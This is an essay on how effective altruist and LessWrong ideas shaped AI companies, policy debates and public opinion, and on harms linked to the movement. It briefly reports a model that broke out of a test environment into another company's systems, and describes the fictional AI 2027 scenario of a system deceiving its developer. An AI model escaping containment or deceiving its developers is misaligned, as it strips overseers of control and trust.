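Anthropic's personal ties to effective altruism are just as clear. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded the company, were among the friends who advised Karnofsky about AI in 2016, and Karnofsky now works there. But Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism, didn't identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. This is hard to take at face value because she is married to Karnofsky, one of the movement's best-known figures, although people can know a movement well without belonging to it.

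In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that he trained as a biologist and began working in AI in 2014 because he thought it would be the fastest way to find treatments for disease. He soon saw that it would also bring serious risks, began working on them by 2016, and asked himself whether to stay in the field. He mentions no blog, book or movement in this part of his account. His concern could have come mainly from watching the technology improve, but his friends included people who had been worrying about AI for years.

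Some journalists overstate the connection. Madata.GR's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός* (2026), a Greek news report, traces Anthropic to the Oxford philosophers who pledged a tenth of their income in 2009, and puts them at the head of the AI revolution. Ord, MacAskill and Young, who launched that pledge, did not found Anthropic and don't run it, though the movement they helped to start overlaps with the company.

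Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. Its shares made many employees very rich, so the overlap with effective altruism now involves far more money. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, argues that many of these people are effective altruists, whether or not they admit it, and that this is bad. Nobody has published a count. The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and the company has pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The founders' percentage is eight times that of the 10% pledge, though a billionaire can pledge a large percentage much more easily. Whether the giving follows effective altruist thinking will depend on where the money goes.

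### Does Lightcone's claim hold up?

| Company | Evidence in Lightcone's footnote | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Legg posted on LessWrong and credits Yudkowsky; Hassabis spoke at the summit | Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel |
| OpenAI | LessWrong ideas influenced founders and early staff; Sutskever attended a CFAR workshop in 2015 | Altman thanked MIRI's director for comments on his essay |
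| Anthropic | Many leaders read LessWrong or write on it | Close ties to Karnofsky; Tallinn led the first funding round |
| xAI | Musk has read LessWrong and *Superintelligence* influenced him | Musk recommended the book in 2014 |
| Meta | None | Yann LeCun, long its chief AI scientist, dismisses the risk of extinction |

The claim is about right if "ideas from LessWrong" covers everything Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their friends wrote or said, but much too strong if the phrase means only what appeared on the website. For Musk and Altman, the best evidence concerns Bostrom's book. Lightcone counts the book because LessWrong heavily influenced it, but Bostrom had defined existential risk seven years before the site opened. The footnote's statement about Anthropic's leaders is plausible, but Lightcone doesn't name any of them or describe what they took from the site.

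Influence on a leader also doesn't mean that the leader did what the writers wanted. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and he founded xAI the same month. He may have been sincere both times, but anyone who counts xAI as a success for the ideas must also accept that it added another competitor in AI.

### Did the warnings speed up the race?

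An ambitious reader could find Yudkowsky's claim that machines could far outthink people exciting, and trust himself to solve alignment in time. Critics of the movement therefore argue that its warnings attracted founders and investors to AI and made the danger arrive sooner.

Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the goal seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Altman was probably teasing Yudkowsky, who thought OpenAI was endangering the world. But his claims are specific. Metz's account supports the one about DeepMind, and Altman himself helped decide to start OpenAI.

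Fear of what others would build also gave people worried about AI a reason to build it themselves. Altman proposed OpenAI so that Google wouldn't be the first to develop advanced AI. Amodei's group left OpenAI over how to handle the risks and started Anthropic, which now competes with it. Each founder could sincerely believe that his involvement made the world safer, but their decisions still increased the number of companies competing to build AI.

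Some safety research had the same effect. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Legg and others published a paper on training AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour. They wanted machines to learn goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used a version of the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment.

In a fundraising appeal that claimed influence over the AI companies, Lightcone Infrastructure also conceded that the harm done by its wider social circle was probably comparable in size to the good, and that the overall balance was unclear. Fundraisers have little reason to say this unless they believe it. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, is harsher, accusing Anthropic of making pious claims about preventing an AI apocalypse while bringing one closer.

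Defenders reply that the companies would have been founded anyway, but with less concern for safety. The first claim is fairly convincing. Google had a team working on deep learning by 2011, before it bought DeepMind, and Facebook, now Meta, opened an AI laboratory in 2013. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Meta is a useful comparison because it has spent enormous sums on AI and Lightcone doesn't claim to have influenced it.

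Even if the AI race would have happened anyway, it could have started several years later. Google had the transformer for five years before ChatGPT came out, and hurried to release its own chatbot only afterwards. The founders who took AGI seriously early were willing to spend heavily on larger models when others doubted that this would work. Yudkowsky and Bostrom probably brought the race forward somewhat by encouraging such people, though nobody has a good way to measure how much.

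Amodei supports the second half of the reply with a theory he calls the "Race to the Top", in which a company that builds AI carefully and still succeeds puts pressure on its rivals to copy its safeguards. When recruits join because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic also began giving outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, and an agreement promoted by the White House has since called for similar steps across the industry. This sequence fits his theory, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic's example led to the agreement.

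Amodei writes that setting an example on safety works better for a company in the lead, but he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". This is Zvi Mowshowitz's main objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can lead the race on safety, and that its rivals respond by speeding up in both. He thinks even Anthropic's safeguards are far from adequate, which would make this a bad trade. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example. Applicants who want to seem a good fit may also praise a safety practice that had little to do with their decision, which would make Amodei's evidence from recruiting less reliable.

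### The delay of November 2026

Amodei (September 2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer and that companies had to slow down so that work on the risks could keep up. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

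Amodei announced that Anthropic was pausing pretraining for six weeks, and StanislavKrym (2026) posted the key paragraph to LessWrong the same day in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei's two main reasons were to better secure the model's weights, the numbers that would let a thief run it, and to improve its alignment. No safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

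The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who want AI to develop much more slowly, estimated how long Anthropic's delay in starting training would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the median in the group's model is only two to three days, or one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so its staff can keep finding better methods and use them when training starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

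Another of Amodei's promises may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland's group estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Using the same group's model, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would meanwhile use the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. None of these measures would add anything near the extra year or two that Amodei had written could greatly reduce the danger.

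These figures rest on one group's model of a process nobody has seen yet, and they measure only part of what Anthropic said it wanted. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if the delay barely changed when the next model became dangerous. A company could also want that security for ordinary business reasons, since its weights are among its most valuable property. But Anthropic had sold shares to the public eleven days before the announcement, and few companies in that position would choose to start their next product late. The decision is reasonable evidence that its leaders' beliefs still affect what it does, at least when the sacrifice is manageable.

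Many critics of the AI companies' approach share the companies' basic beliefs. Amodei thinks a pause in AI development is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian governments might get ahead, and that careful companies can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown.

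## How far have the ideas reached governments and the public?

An international slowdown of the kind Lifland wants would depend on governments, and therefore on what officials and voters believe. Most of them came across the arguments about AI risk long after the founders of the AI companies did, and seldom on LessWrong. Their sources were a website, a bestselling book and, in September 2026, a researcher's resignation. View and sales counts give a rough idea of the audience, but it is much harder to find a law or a decision that someone made because of what they had read.

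### What did the vice president do after reading *AI 2027*?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander helped write it. In the story, a fictional American company uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, China steals one of them, and the race that follows leaves little time for safety. By late 2027 the company has evidence that its newest system is deceiving it. The story has two endings. In one, the company carries on, and within a few years the AI systems kill nearly everyone. In the other, it goes back to a system whose reasoning people can follow, and humanity survives under the control of a small group.

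Lightcone Infrastructure, which designed the story's website, counted more than 9 million views by late 2025. It guessed that articles, videos and posts about the story had reached another 100 million people, though the two most popular videos account for only about 13 million of those. A view can last a few seconds, and one person can make several, so the number of people who finished the story must be far below 9 million. Lightcone claimed about 30% of the credit for the story's impact but said it thought the story's dates were too early.

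The best-known reader of Kokotajlo's paper is JD Vance, the US vice president. Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, questioned Kokotajlo for the New York Times, and later that month Vance told Douthat that he had read the paper. According to Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, Douthat set existential risk aside when he asked Vance about AI's possible downsides. But he also asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

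People interpreted Vance's few sentences about a pause differently. Some who wanted the story to succeed were disappointed that he treated a pause mainly as a risk of losing to China. Others replied that American officials had viewed every new technology in terms of competition with China for more than a decade, so a vice president not dismissing a pause outright was a remarkable result for one piece of writing.

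The administration kept promoting deregulation and new data centres. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that Vance sounded more uneasy than his colleagues when a Christian podcaster asked him about the end times. He was uneasy about treating AI as a person and about some of its uses, which aren't the dangers Kokotajlo wrote about. The record therefore shows that Vance read the story, but not that it changed any policy.

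In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call on governments to ban the development of superintelligence everywhere, because they expect it to kill everyone. The book became a New York Times bestseller. Sales are better evidence of interest than page views because buyers have to pay, but a book can make the list by selling several thousand copies in a week. Some former officials endorsed it, including former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Their endorsements show that the argument had become respectable, which it wasn't when Karnofsky looked for expert support in 2012.

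Nearly twice as many people visited LessWrong in 2025 as in earlier years, according to Lightcone's figures. Some came because chatbots had recommended the site as a good place to discuss AI.

### The same list of dangers in Beijing

Matt Clifford, a British technology investor, helped prepare the UK government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and visited China beforehand. He was struck that people there used much the same categories of AI risk as posts on LessWrong or the EA Forum. At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, he heard a presentation about AI systems that copy themselves and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

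Lightcone quotes this as evidence of LessWrong's reach. In the same answer, though, Clifford said he didn't know enough about the history to judge "how much of that is causal". He pointed to the many "track II" talks, which are unofficial meetings between academics and former officials from different countries. Some Western participants may have got their list from the forums, but anyone worried about dangerous technology would include nuclear and biological weapons. The mention of machines that copy themselves is a better sign of a shared source, although that idea is also older than LessWrong.

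Lightcone has a clearer example from the British government, though it concerns COVID rather than AI. Dominic Cummings, who took part in the decisions as Boris Johnson's chief adviser, has described how a specific LessWrong post affected the government's response. For AI law, Lightcone offers only its impression that ideas from LessWrong substantially influenced the debates over the EU's AI Act and two Californian bills.

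### Fellows, sponsors and two Californian bills

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy funded, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority, and through Horizon it was funding staff for people who write AI policy.

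We know the payments were made, but can only infer their effect on policy. A fellow may disagree with the funder, and a member of Congress can ignore a fellow. Still, most congressional offices have nobody else who knows much about AI, so a fellow who does can have a lot of influence over what the member hears. Measuring that influence would require comparing draft bills from offices with and without fellows.

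In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against disasters that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Groups in California can sponsor a bill by helping to draft it and lobbying for it. One sponsor of SB 1047 was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Another, Economic Security California Action, campaigns mostly about economic power and has no obvious connection to the forums. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

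A year later Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, a narrower law that makes the biggest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. The bill's sponsors included the Secure AI Project, co-founded by Nick Beckstead. Beckstead's thesis had helped turn effective altruists towards the far future, and he had overseen Open Philanthropy's early grants to the movement. Of the examples here, this one comes closest to linking the ideas to a law. But Wiener chose to introduce the bill, legislators voted for it, and academics Newsom had consulted after his veto also influenced its contents.

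Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, looks for influence in the wording of SB 1047 by comparing it with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Under the Blueprint, a safe system is one that doesn't cause harm in ordinary use, for instance by discriminating against people. SB 1047 was mainly about rare disasters, including those that malicious users might cause, so a model could be safe by one definition but not the other. Wang traces SB 1047's idea of safety to early cybernetics, transhumanism and the community that now works on existential risk.

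This account explains well how the two ideas differ. But similar wording is weak evidence of where Wiener got his idea, because a legislator who has never heard of Yudkowsky could also want to prevent a cyberattack that costs $500 million.

Officials have also resisted the focus on extinction. Wang recalls that Kamala Harris, then vice president, asked at the British summit whether it is not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with a deepfake. President Biden's executive order on AI covered civil rights and job losses as well as biological weapons.

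### Why did Sanders propose a ban?

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, has gone further than other prominent American politicians. In February 2026, after meetings with technology leaders in California, he told an audience at Stanford that Congress and the public had "not a clue" how fast AI was coming (Lauren Gambino, *‘Slow this thing down’*, Guardian). He met Yudkowsky that year, and also made a video with Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research. On September 3, he announced legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence and repeated his call for a pause on advanced AI, according to Axios (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

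Yudkowsky and Soares had asked for much the same thing a year earlier. The meeting is on record, and it is reasonable to infer that it had some effect. But when Sanders held a discussion with American and Chinese scientists in April, he instead cited a 2023 statement by hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The panel also discussed the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the odds of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%.

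The 2023 statement came from the Center for AI Safety, so Sanders may have been hearing from the same network indirectly. He has also spent decades opposing the power of billionaires, several of whom now run AI companies. He might therefore have wanted to restrain the industry whatever he thought about extinction, although a permanent ban on superintelligence is an unusual way to protect jobs.

Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen objected to the Chinese guests at Sanders's April event. Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could sit down together.

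### Do messages about AI risk change minds?

Some AI safety groups now spend money on persuading the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes sponsored social media posts, partnerships with video makers such as Hank Green, and an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for experienced creators. A trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI risk featuring Ladish, has had 5.8 million views on YouTube. The view count doesn't show whether viewers became more worried, which experiments could test.

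In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described the harm it does today, or described its benefits. Those who saw the headlines about catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias. In general, participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction.

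The second finding is evidence against the complaint from some AI ethics researchers that talk of extinction is a distraction. With a sample this large, the experiments would probably have detected a big distraction effect. However, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that the experiments tested individuals. A government office or a foundation has a fixed budget, so money it spends on preventing extinction can't go to another problem, even if everyone who works there cares equally about both.

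In the study behind the first finding, people read headlines and then answered questions. It shows that a message can move opinion for a few minutes, but not whether people were still worried a month later or would have voted differently.

Long debates seem to do little to change well-informed people's minds. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records. They spent weeks reading and debating each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median stayed close to 0.1%. The groups were small, and the organisers had chosen people who already disagreed, so the results don't show how a newcomer would respond to the same arguments. They do suggest that a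 well-written essay is unlikely to persuade someone who has already considered the arguments and rejected them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 one employee's decision to quit got more attention than any of these campaigns. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On September 8 he resigned and explained why on X, where he had fewer than a hundred followers. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By September 25 his posts had 173 million views, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so this figure isn't comparable with the 9 million visits to *AI 2027*.

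Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than one in ten.

More than two dozen members of Congress called for action. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. He, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all endorsed finding ways to pace AI development, although Musk also called the affair a psy-op. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but thought talk of armageddon irresponsible. Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax, and China dismissed the warning as fearmongering.

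Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year. That year included the bestselling book and much of the influencer campaign. People may pay more attention to an insider who gives up a job than to a writer who has been predicting disaster for two decades. However, the poll measured only how important people think AI is, not whether they expect extinction.

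The timing also helped, because Coxon's audience had just seen an example of the kind of thing he feared. OpenAI had reported in July that one of its models, not yet on the market, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late August, the evaluation group METR revealed that the episode was worse than people had first understood. That month, Joe Benton, who had been on Britain's mathematical olympiad team with Coxon, left Anthropic's safety team with a warning similar to Coxon's.

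### Was Coxon a worried engineer or a long-standing believer?

*Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal profile, traces Coxon's interest in AI to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he came across at school. After studying mathematics at Cambridge, he joined London's rationalist community and lived at Newspeak House, a shared home and events venue for people interested in technology and politics. He has said he identifies with rationalist thinking but not with some of the habits that go with it, such as polyamory and veganism. He joined OpenAI in 2023. Kokotajlo, a former colleague there, urged him to resign as they walked through the Berkeley campus.

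Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that, contrary to newspaper accounts, Coxon was already an effective altruist when he took jobs at AI companies, that he took them to change the companies from within, and that he timed his warning with help from a practised network. Goertzel cites a fellowship at Newspeak House in 2021 and a reported $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022, but admits that public records no longer confirm the figure. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence, and so has an obvious reason to want the warning discredited.

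He is right that Coxon had met these ideas before he worked on AI, which the headlines about an alarmed engineer left out. The rest of his account fits the facts less well. Someone who joins an AI company to make it safer would normally ask to work on safety, but Coxon worked on making models more capable. A former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher" who was never among the loudest critics. Coxon noticed safety staff leaving OpenAI and assumed that governments would step in if necessary. After the July incident he considered moving to safety research, then decided that even this would make him "complicit in the race".

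His case looks more like the gap between believing an argument and acting on it. He had known the argument for about ten years, but by his own account he acted because of what he saw in the summer of 2026, and a friend from the same circles encouraged him. He also did not do it for money. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he couldn't profit if his warning made the company seem more powerful. He now hopes to explain the coming years to the public in the style of *AI 2027*.

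### The campaign against the warnings

Within days, accounts on X were calling effective altruism a doomer cult and linking AI safety to the "woke left". The White House reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". The movement's name, which 17 people in Oxford had chosen by vote in 2011, was now an insult in national politics.

Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. All nine became much more common immediately after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people connected with the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups that the AI industry supports. Others had no known links to the industry, and some were left-wing critics who thought fears about AI were hype.

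Johnston chose accounts because they were pushing these arguments, so his data can't show what share of all criticism the industry was behind. He also founded a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies, and he concedes that AI safety groups have plenty of money and deserve scrutiny too. His evidence does show that well-funded people were promoting both sides. A reader who distrusts Coxon because of his friends' funders therefore has the same reason to distrust many of the people attacking him.

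### Does it matter where a warning comes from?

Some critics had no such connections, including Josh Marshall, the founder of the political news site Talking Points Memo. He was already troubled by how prominent the movement was in AI, and cited Coxon's years among the London rationalists as one of the latest examples. In his article for the site, *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, he calls the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism a mixture of absurd ideas. He says it gives him "a lot of pause" that so many people who predict disaster come from this world. He admits that he lacks the expertise to judge AI, and adds that AI isn't necessarily fine even if the philosophies are absurd.

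The concession matters because the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Assuming that it does is called the genetic fallacy. Marshall mainly criticizes the movement's concern with people who may live millions of years from now. That criticism doesn't apply here, because Coxon and Hubinger were talking about the next ten years.

Marshall's case is stronger if we treat the warnings as testimony. Most people can't check an argument about neural networks, so they go by how many experts are worried, which only works if the experts reached their views independently. Suppose you give a danger a 10% chance of being real, and think each expert is twice as likely to warn about it if it is real as if it isn't. Warnings from three independent experts should raise your estimate to about 47%. If all three are repeating what they read in the same book, they count as one expert, and your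 estimate should rise only to about 18%.

Coxon read Bostrom at school, and Hubinger chose his research topic partly because of a LessWrong post. Their views are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be. But they have also seen evidence that Bostrom never had, such as how recent models behave inside AI companies. Some scientists with no ties to the forums now share the worry, which also makes the warnings harder to attribute to one subculture.

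*Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) makes the argument from origins at greater length. Ian Duncan, a software engineer, thinks the public can't judge how serious the warning is without understanding the people who give it, and his essay includes accounts of abuse in the community. He also describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, where nearly 500 people, some of them employees of AI organisations, listened to songs and readings about humanity's possible end. Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, told the room he didn't think they were going to make it.

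A belief that people share with their friends and mark with an annual ritual is hard to give up, even if the evidence for it weakens. That is a good reason to give less weight to their confidence, and equally to the confidence of someone whose friends and salary depend on the belief that AI is safe.

Rao objects to how effective altruists reason. He thinks they are good at stating uncertainty as a number, such as 60% instead of 80%, but bad at doubting the framework that produced the number. They seldom ask whether another discipline or moral tradition might account for something theirs leaves out. Unlike a complaint about whom they associate with, this objection could point to an actual error, though a critic would still have to find it.

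Scott Alexander considered the psychologist Steven Pinker's dismissive posts about people who fear AI to be personal attacks. Pinker denied this and addressed the substance of their debate in an open letter that made four arguments. The first was that the pessimists wrongly treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn many facts about the world only by observation and experiment.

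Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that later models will be more intelligent still. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, much as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He reminded Pinker that in 2022 they had disagreed about whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. Larger models did overcome them, and by the time of the letter an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

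Alexander clearly makes the stronger case about capability in this exchange, but he would need a separate argument to show that a machine cleverer than people would have aims that endanger them. Pinker continued the debate in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an essay that distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. A person can want AI companies to test their products carefully and still think that extinction is very unlikely.

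## What harm has come from acting on the ideas?

The worst cases that critics cite against effective altruism and the rationalists involve a huge fraud, several mental breakdowns and six deaths. The people responsible did not all act on the same ideas, and only some of those ideas came from the forums.

### Sam Bankman-Fried's bets

Bankman-Fried was a physics student and already a utilitarian when he had lunch with the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill in 2012. He was thinking of working on animal welfare, but MacAskill suggested that he might do more good by earning a lot and giving much of it away, an approach known as earning to give. Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street and donated about half his salary. He then founded his own trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. LessWrong readers had discussed earning to give for years,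 but Bankman-Fried heard the case for it from MacAskill, and he grew up hearing utilitarian arguments from his parents, both law professors.

Bankman-Fried took expected value further than almost anyone else who believed in it. Most people get less from a second million dollars than from the first, so they refuse to stake everything on double or nothing, even at slightly favourable odds. He thought this hardly applied to donors, because the world's problems are so large that the last billion does almost as much good as the first. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing the only one, and he was willing to play. Cowen objected that anyone who kept playing would end up with nothing. Bankman-Fried answered that they might end up with something enormously valuable.

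Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02 (0.51 × 2), so someone who cares only about expected value should never stop. After ten rounds the expected number is about 1.22, but this average comes from a chance of about one in 840 that there are 1,024 Earths and a near certainty that there are none. Gamblers normally avoid ruin by staking only part of their money. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for people who will bet many times, they would stake 2% of it at these odds. In 2020 Bankman-Fried discussed a different bet on Twitter. The Kelly stake was $10,000, and he wrote that he would stake more like $50,000.

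This attitude explains why he took enormous risks, but not why he took them with other people's money. Alameda secretly borrowed billions of dollars that belonged to FTX's customers. When the customers tried to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

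The best evidence that Sam Bankman-Fried's philosophy contributed to his fraud is the testimony of Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been his girlfriend. She said he didn't think utilitarians could justify rules against lying and stealing, and that the only rule he accepted was to do whatever produced the most good. Ellison had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence, but her account fits what he had told Cowen.

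Yudkowsky had warned against this kind of reasoning in a 2008 essay, "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". He argued that people are very good at finding unselfish reasons to seize power, so anyone who concludes that a crime would serve the greater good should distrust the conclusion. That warning appears in The Sequences but not in the four-step argument for giving. Someone who treats those four steps as the whole of ethics has no reason to rule out theft in advance.

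Some people think Bankman-Fried never believed in effective altruism. The EA Forum discussion *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* quotes three theories about him from Nate Soares of MIRI. The first is that he used effective altruism to improve his reputation, and the second is that he meant well but was reckless. The third, which Soares partly credits to Habryka, is that people who exploit a community usually tell themselves that their behaviour is justified. After FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried told a Vox reporter that talk of ethics was largely a "dumb game" people play to be liked, which supports the first theory. But he had given away half his salary long before he was famous, and the third theory fits both the remark and the donations.

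Charities lost money they had been counting on. The FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 to support work on the long-term future, had committed more than $160 million by September. Its whole team resigned on November 10 and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Other organisations, including Lightcone, had to return money they had already received. Effective Ventures, then the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay the bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022.

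Customers recovered more than expected, partly because the estate sold FTX's shares in Anthropic for about $1.3 billion. Most have got back at least the dollar value of their accounts in November 2022, though those who held bitcoin missed a large rise in its price. Bankman-Fried's investments became valuable, but he had made them without his customers' consent.

Time reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned leading effective altruists years earlier about Bankman-Fried's honesty and management. The warnings gave the movement a reason to be slower to celebrate him, though they came before the theft and so couldn't have revealed it.

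### Breakdowns at Leverage and MIRI

Leverage Research, which Geoff Anders founded in 2011, aimed to improve the world by first understanding and improving its own staff. It helped organise the 2013 Bay Area summit, where effective altruists met people from MIRI and CFAR. Many of its staff lived together and spent long sessions examining one another's beliefs, using a theory of psychology that Anders had developed.

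In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage, published an account of her time there. She wrote that the group's plan for saving the world depended on young staff becoming as capable as Elon Musk. Factions came to believe that their rivals had planted harmful forces in their minds, and some members called these forces demons. Curzi described severe psychological symptoms that lasted long after the group broke up in 2019. An inquiry commissioned by Leverage found that most of the former members who took part valued their time there, while a few had been badly hurt.

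Leverage shared the rationalists' ambition to save the world by thinking better, but it developed its own theory and ran its own sessions. Its structure probably did more harm than anything its members had read. A member's managers could also be their housemates and psychological guides, so a member who doubted the theory risked losing their job, their home and most of their friends at once.

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, responded on LessWrong with her own story. During a psychotic episode in 2017, she believed she was evil and had done terrible damage to the world. She described colleagues who expected AI to arrive soon, thought very few people could prevent a disaster, and kept much of their research secret. These views resemble the heroic responsibility that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter demands of himself. Alexander put more of the blame on drugs and a small circle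 of friends, and Taylor disputed parts of his account.

People with psychosis often build their delusions from what already matters to them, as religious patients do with God and the devil. Taylor's beliefs about AI could therefore have shaped her fears without making her ill. But secrecy and the feeling that everyone's survival depends on your work would be hard on anybody, and both came directly from how MIRI's staff understood AI risk.

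### The Zizians

The Zizians are a small group around Jack "Ziz" LaSota, who came to the Bay Area after reading rationalist writing and attended CFAR's events. The Associated Press links six deaths to the group and describes its members as very bright young computer scientists whose views on AI, gender, veganism and the treatment of animals seem radical (*A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, ABC News, 2026). LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

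LaSota turned against the wider community years before anyone died. In November 2019 she and three others, wearing robes and masks, blocked the exits of a camp in Sonoma County where CFAR was holding a reunion. They accused MIRI and CFAR of covering up sexual misconduct and discriminating against transgender women. Police arrested all four. Rationalists then kept LaSota away from their events, and some put up a website warning about the group.

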